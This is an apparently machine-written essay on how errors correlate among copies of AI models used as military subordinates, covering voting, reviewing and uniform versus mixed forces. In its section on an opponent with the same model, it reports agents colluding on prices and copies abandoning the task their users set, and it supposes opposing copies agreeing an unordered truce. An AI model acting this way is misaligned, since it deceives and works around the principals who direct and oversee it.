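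A program then combined the copies' reports as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the truth 95 per cent of the time. With one report, the range contained the truth 94.0 per cent of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, it was much narrower and contained the truth only 26.3 per cent of the time. With 16 reports, it contained the truth 40.0 per cent of the time when all were on the same memo and 92.7 per cent when each was on a different memo.

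The averaging formula is exact for Bara's mathematical model of this situation, which shows how the two kinds of shared error combine. Let σ² be the variance of the error in the source, ν² the variance of the error a copy makes in reading it, and γ the correlation between two copies' reading errors. Then

ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

Bara measured σ² at about 2,519 and ν² at about 5,108. If the copies had made independent reading errors, ρ would be 0.33, and any number of copies reading one memo would be worth at most 3.0 reports. But the copies shared most of their reading errors. The measured γ was 0.719, which raises ρ to 0.81 and lowers the limit to 1.2 reports.

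A commander cannot always tell from the reports whether they have one source or several, because the wording may be identical either way. Bara tried to identify reports with a common origin by using a program that grouped them by similarity of wording. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports were written differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of real sources changed fourfold.

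### Different models with the same wrong answer

Errors do the most damage in a vote when several voters make the same one. If seven of ten copies each give a different wrong answer, the three correct copies still win. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two different models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong.

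On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

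These percentages don't measure how often two models fail together, because they count only the questions that both got wrong. They matter for inspection as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was often stronger for models from its own company. If a copy at headquarters reviews another copy's plan, the same effect could be extreme, because the reviewer is likely to find the plan's mistakes sensible.

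The models date from 2025 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers. In open-ended work, two copies that both make a mistake have more ways to make different ones.

### Errors that show up as disagreement

*ExComm* (2026) reports more hopeful results for open-ended work. Four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite worked separately on competition mathematics and on general research tasks that needed web searches and files. Language models acting as critics then classified the copies' intermediate errors by what the other copies believed at the same step.

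| What the other copies believed | Mathematics (%) | Research tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Something that contradicted the error | 71.5 | 67.0 |
| The same wrong thing | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Nothing on the matter | 22.9 | 19.4 |

About seven errors in ten left a visible contradiction between copies. *ExComm* describes a system that looked for these contradictions after each step, checked them with tools such as web search, and sent the correction to the copies concerned. It also steered copies away from plans that were too similar. Copies using the system corrected 38.7 per cent of their errors before the final answer, compared with 18.5 per cent for copies working separately. Four copies that worked separately and then voted got 39.8 per cent of the tasks right on average, compared with 34.1 per cent for one copy.

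The experiments counted different things, which may be why these figures look inconsistent with the Hanabi results. In Hanabi, the copies read one record and answered one question about each player. In the *ExComm* tasks, each copy made a long series of choices and searches, so sampling soon gave the copies different contexts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small model from 2025, and the weaker models in Hanabi shared fewer of their errors. The critics may also have undercounted shared errors, since a language model can miss a mistake that it would make itself.

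The contradictions stop being useful once none are left. If a perfect system removed every error that another copy contradicted, errors shared by the copies would make up about a fifth of the remaining errors in mathematics and two fifths in the research tasks. Checking copies against each other would therefore leave a commander with fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be ones that no copy could point out.

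### A claim that voting makes copies almost perfect

Some engineers expect far more from voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company Lyzr that breaks a task into small steps and has several agents vote on each one. The researchers claim that agents that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time can meet the "six sigma" manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million, when up to 13 of them vote.

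The arithmetic is correct for independent errors. Five voters with a 5 per cent error rate produce a wrong majority 0.12 per cent of the time, and 13 voters about once in a million. Patel and colleagues justify assuming independence by giving the agents different random seeds and sampling temperatures, but the estimation study shows why this is not enough. Although separate draws on a given question are independent of one another, the weights give every draw the same chance of being wrong on that question.

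Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors and give a formula for them. If *F* is the failure rate of independent voters and *p* the error rate of one voter, the group's failure rate is at most

(1 − ρ) × *F* + ρ × *p*

The paper concludes that 11 voters can meet the standard with a correlation of up to about 0.99, but this does not follow from its formula. Eleven independent voters fail about 5.8 times in a million, so *F* is 0.0000058. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.0000058 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one failure in 200.

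They solved incorrectly for the largest permissible correlation, ρ. Their expression is actually the smallest permissible value of 1 − ρ. Eleven voters miss the standard even with no correlation, as their own calculation of the number of voters confirms. Thirteen voters meet it only if the correlation stays below about 0.00005.

Their own measurements are far above that. The table applies their formula to 13 voters at the correlations they report.

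| Voters | Reported correlation | Failure rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.42 | 1 in 48 |
| Copies of one model, with more variation from sampling | 0.18 | 1 in 111 |
| Models from different families | 0.08 | 1 in 250 |
| What the standard requires | 0.00005 or less | 1 in 294,000 |

The formula is not a true upper limit either. It assumes that all the voters act as one on a share ρ of cases and independently on the rest, but errors can have the same correlation in other ways. Suppose that 1.55 per cent of cases are hard, and that each of 11 voters is wrong 60 per cent of the time on those and about 4.1 per cent of the time on the others. The overall error rate is still 5 per cent and the correlation still 0.1, but in about one case in 86 most of the voters are wrong. Whether the group then gives a wrong answer depends on whether the mistaken voters choose the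 same wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they often would.

Voting is still worthwhile, because it cuts the failure rate on a single decision from 5 per cent to one in 250, about a twelfth of what it was. But over 100 separate decisions, a rate of one in 250 gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one failure, compared with 0.03 per cent at six sigma. Six sigma would also be hard to confirm by testing, because a system that met it would fail only three or four times in a million checked decisions.

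Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors that all the agents share. Their method of adding voters does not help, because the system starts with five and adds more only when the vote is close, which happened on about 11 per cent of steps. If all five copies share an error, they all vote for it, and the system accepts the wrong answer without adding any voters.

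## Choosing between a uniform and a mixed force

A commander can choose between a uniform and a mixed force for each task rather than for a whole operation, depending on whether the units need to catch each other's errors or make matching choices. Five identical copies voting on a plan are a poor safeguard because they may all vote for the same wrong one. If the same five copies lose contact and need to regroup, their similarity helps them choose the same meeting place.

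### A procedure

1. List the tasks in the operation and the decisions that units may have to make without contact.
2. For each decision, ask what happens if two units choose alike and what happens if they choose differently. Mark it "same" if a difference would do harm, and "different" if a match would waste or endanger a unit.
3. Mark a task "check" if its purpose is to catch another unit's mistakes.
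4. Split any task that has more than one mark.
5. Assign subordinates according to the table below, and settle in the order whatever it can settle.
6. Rehearse with the links cut, and count how often units fail together as well as how often each one fails.

| Mark | Assign | Put in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Copies of one model | The place or action by name, and a reserve |
| Different | Numbered copies of one model | Each copy's number and a way of counting the options |
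| Check | A test against the world, separate evidence, another model or a person | What counts as a failure, and who acts on it |
| None | Whichever model does the work best | Purpose and limits |

In the operation at the mill, the rallying point is marked "same". The choice between two fords is marked "different" if one company is enough to hold each ford. The artillery's fire plan is marked both "same" and "different", because the gunners and Second Company must have the same idea of where the company will be, and somebody must also check that the planned fire won't hit the company.

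### What mixing costs

Different models agree less often than identical copies do, as Ballestero and colleagues found when they rewarded players for matching. A commander can make up for this by naming the rallying point in the order, but can't name a place for every situation.

Different models also have less of the knowledge needed to judge each other's work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had several models look for them. Models from other developers raised 1,995 false alarms. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of these to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly claims that some feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer without knowledge of a piece of bridging equipment might likewise reject a sound plan to use it.

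A weaker model can also lower the quality of the whole group. According to *When Agents Disagree* (2026), adding a below-average member raises the chance that somebody has the best answer but lowers the average quality of the answers, so the result depends on how well someone can pick the best one, and a team of one is best if nobody can.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) gives more support to mixing. Two agents that differed in both model and persona did better at voting and debate than sixteen identical ones. Differences in persona alone also helped. Voting and debate exist to correct mistakes, so these results support using mixed groups as checks, but they don't suggest that a mixed force would find one rallying point.

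Finally, a commander with three models has to learn how each of them behaves.

### Checks that add little

A check adds independence if whatever misled the first unit is unlikely to mislead the checker too. Rewording the instructions rarely achieves this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. By the averaging formula, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges, and changing how they were asked made almost no difference.

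| Version of the task | Independent judges |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 2.18 |
| Reworded instructions | 2.17 |
| Answers listed in reverse order | 2.15 |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.5 | 2.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.94 |

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on one pair in eleven, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

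*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on estimating quantities, telling copies to break a problem down in different ways, such as from the top down or from the bottom up, had no discernible effect.

A second review by the same copy may do harm. When Song had a model review its work once in the original conversation, it scored 27.1 per cent on F1, a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its reported errors are real. When the model reviewed its work twice in the same conversation, it scored 21.7. A fresh copy that saw only the finished work scored 28.6, so the fresh start itself helped little.

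### Checks that add independence

A physical test can catch an error that reviewers share. If two reviewers read a map and agree that Second Company can wade across the ford, a drone can measure the depth without relying on their weights or their map. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. Without a statement of what the program is for, a reviewer from another model family can only compare code with code, and it can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down. For a plan, the commander's intent can serve as that statement. A copy can still weaken a physical test if it decides where to measure or misreads the result.

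Copies that gather evidence separately can catch errors in one another's reports if their observations overlap. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scripted scouts. Each scout reported part of the truth, the parts overlapped, and one scout lied some of the time. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy on choosing routes, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. Overlap makes it possible to detect a false report, but the model has to use it. Overlapping patrols also cover less ground.

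In Song's experiment, two fresh copies of the author model found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one fresh copy and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many as the mixed pair (76 against 82 of 145 errors), so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored lower than the author model did when reviewing its own work. Song worked alone and could not verify some of the records. The result also depends on which runs he paired, because single reviews by fresh copies found between 29 and 56 errors.

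Models from different families don't necessarily make different errors. In Kohli's panel, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured agreement on hard exam questions at 0.879 within families and 0.834 between them. If we treat these figures as correlations, thirty agents from one family are worth 1.13 independent agents, and thirty from three families are worth 1.17. An operator should therefore choose a second model by measuring how often the two fail together on his own kind of task.

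**Human reviewers.** People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. By the averaging formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5. Kohli estimates that ten people judging sentences are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This is probably too high, because people also defined the correct answers. A human reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the copies' verdict, because the reviewer may otherwise adopt their mistake.

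People also raise false alarms. Beaumaster and Schrater examined data on players of the board game Diplomacy, who judged whether messages were lies. The players were right about 91.4 per cent of messages, but would have been right about 94.9 per cent if they had believed everything. Acting on their suspicions would be worthwhile only if believing a lie did more than six times as much harm as a false accusation.

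### How to organise a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest controlled comparison of team structures. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less time to reason.

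| Structure | Tasks completed (%) | Turns of reasoning | Error spread (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, no contact | 37.0 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that talk to one another | 47.7 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and talk between agents | 45.2 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that separate agents failed 17 times as often as single agents. They failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53.4 per cent, which is only 1.2 times as often. After allowing for other differences between the structures, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between error spread and performance. Teams with a coordinator did better than agents with no contact, because the coordinator could check the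 agents' work before combining it, but they did no better overall than a single agent.

The benefit depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, coordinated teams completed 63.1 per cent of the work, compared with 34.9 per cent for single agents. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe and placing the materials, while a team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the stores and a third do the work. A commander could similarly divide a search among ten copies but should leave the sequence of a river crossing to one.

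The most robust finding was that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. The models date from 2025 and have since improved, so more tasks may now be past that point. The separate agents also resemble isolated companies only loosely, because they worked on one shared result and the system joined their answers without comparing them.

On web searches, mixed-model teams under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. Mixed teams without a coordinator gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. When teams combined strong and weak models from the same developer, a weak coordinator with strong subordinates did better than the reverse. This fits mission command, which also needs capable people where the decisions are made.

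Copies of one model can find different things if they look in different places. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a shared forum. The Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Separate agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so a commander might assign most copies to sectors and leave a few free to search anywhere.

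Copies with identical habits can also overload a resource they share. In another experiment, Anthropic's agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. They sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Ten companies that all call for artillery the moment the radio works could block the channel in the same way. A commander should therefore mark radio time "different" and give each copy its own slot.

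### Repairing every copy at once

Nichols pointed out that engineers who find a flaw in one copy can correct it in all of them. Flaws also show up sooner in a uniform force. Suppose a flaw causes a mistake in one decision in 200, and each copy makes 20 decisions a day. A single copy has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the flaw on a given day, and ten copies have a 63 per cent chance. But all ten copies carry the flaw until somebody notices it.

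The quickest fix is to add a sentence to the standing instructions, which can be sent in a short message. A copy that is out of contact won't receive it, so the commander should expect the old behaviour from any copy that hasn't confirmed the change. Retraining the model can change its behaviour more thoroughly, but the force is mixed until every vehicle has the new weights.

A repair can also introduce a new fault in every copy. For example, most of Anthropic's newer models avoided conflicts in the game-building experiment by hardly working together. The commander therefore has to repeat his exercises on the repaired model, including those the old version passed.

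If one of three models in a mixed force turns out to be unsafe, the commander can withdraw it and rely on the other two. With a uniform force, he has to choose between using the flawed copies and stopping them all.

### An opponent with the same model

An enemy may obtain the model by capturing a vehicle, downloading it if the developer has published the weights, or renting it from the same supplier. He can then run the same trials as the commander. He doesn't have Second Company's order, but he can see the flood and the ford, guess several likely orders, and run the model a hundred times on each.

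Some invented figures illustrate the possible loss. If the enemy hasn't prepared, Second Company stops the column 90 per cent of the time at the ford and 70 per cent at the cutting. If he has prepared for the place it chooses, those rates fall to 30 and 20 per cent. A copy that always goes to the ford does best in exercises against an unprepared enemy, but would succeed only 30 per cent of the time against one who had run the model. If it goes to the ford with probability 5/11, or about 45 per cent, and otherwise to the cutting, it succeeds about 52 per cent of the time whichever place the enemy prepares for.

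The copy should make this choice with a random-number tool and a secret seed, as in the shuffled search. If its commander and the gunners have the seed, they still know where the company will go.

The enemy can also use his copy to design deceptions. He can test thousands of dummy tanks and false messages on it, and those that fool it most reliably would probably fool every copy in the force. Against a mixed force he would have to fool several models, though their shared errors would make this easier.

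Both sides might also use the same model for their subordinates, and copies on opposite sides of a battle might then reach a truce that neither commander had ordered. Nobody appears to have tested this in a military setting, but AI agents have cooperated in other competitions. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. In the contest over rewriting a program, some copies of Mythos 5 held a tournament to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

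### Ten searchers and three reviewers

Suppose ten copies search ten sectors for an enemy column, and three reviewers read their reports. The procedure divides the work as follows.

| Decision | Mark | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| How to count the sectors, what counts as a sighting, where to meet | Same | One model, with the answers in the order |
| Which sector to search, when to use the radio | Different | A number for each copy |
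| Whether a report shows the column | Check | Reviewers, and a test that doesn't rely on them |

The search succeeds if any reviewer recognizes the column, so the important figure is how often all of them miss it. The percentages below are only illustrative. They come from the Hanabi experiment, and nobody has shown that they apply to drone reports. The table's last column assumes an independent test, such as a second flight with a heat sensor, that catches half of what the reviewers miss.

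| Reviewers | Missed by all (%) | Missed after the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Opus 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Three copies of Opus 5.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Three different models | 7.5 | 3.8 |

Of 1,000 reports that show the column, three copies would miss 90 and three different models would miss 75. Adding the test to the mixed reviewers would reduce the misses to about 38. One copy with the test would miss fewer reports than three different models without it, so a commander who can make only one improvement should add the test.

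The three reviewers should work from the original pictures, not from one copy's summary. In the Hanabi games, teams whose players all adopted one copy's reading did worse than teams whose errors were independent, by 20 to 36 percent of the gap between a cautious team and a fully informed one. When each player used a separate answer from the same model, the loss was 15 to 19 percent of that gap.

The test has to cover the sectors the reviewers have cleared, because that is where their misses are. If the drones can revisit only three of the ten sectors, chosen at random, the test catches about 15 per cent of the misses instead of 50, and the mixed reviewers' rate falls only from 7.5 to 6.4 per cent.

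The commander should also measure how well the test works on reports the reviewers got wrong. A column under thick trees may be hard both to see in a photograph and to detect by its heat. If the test catches half of all columns but only a quarter of those the reviewers missed, 5.6 per cent of all columns would still go undetected.
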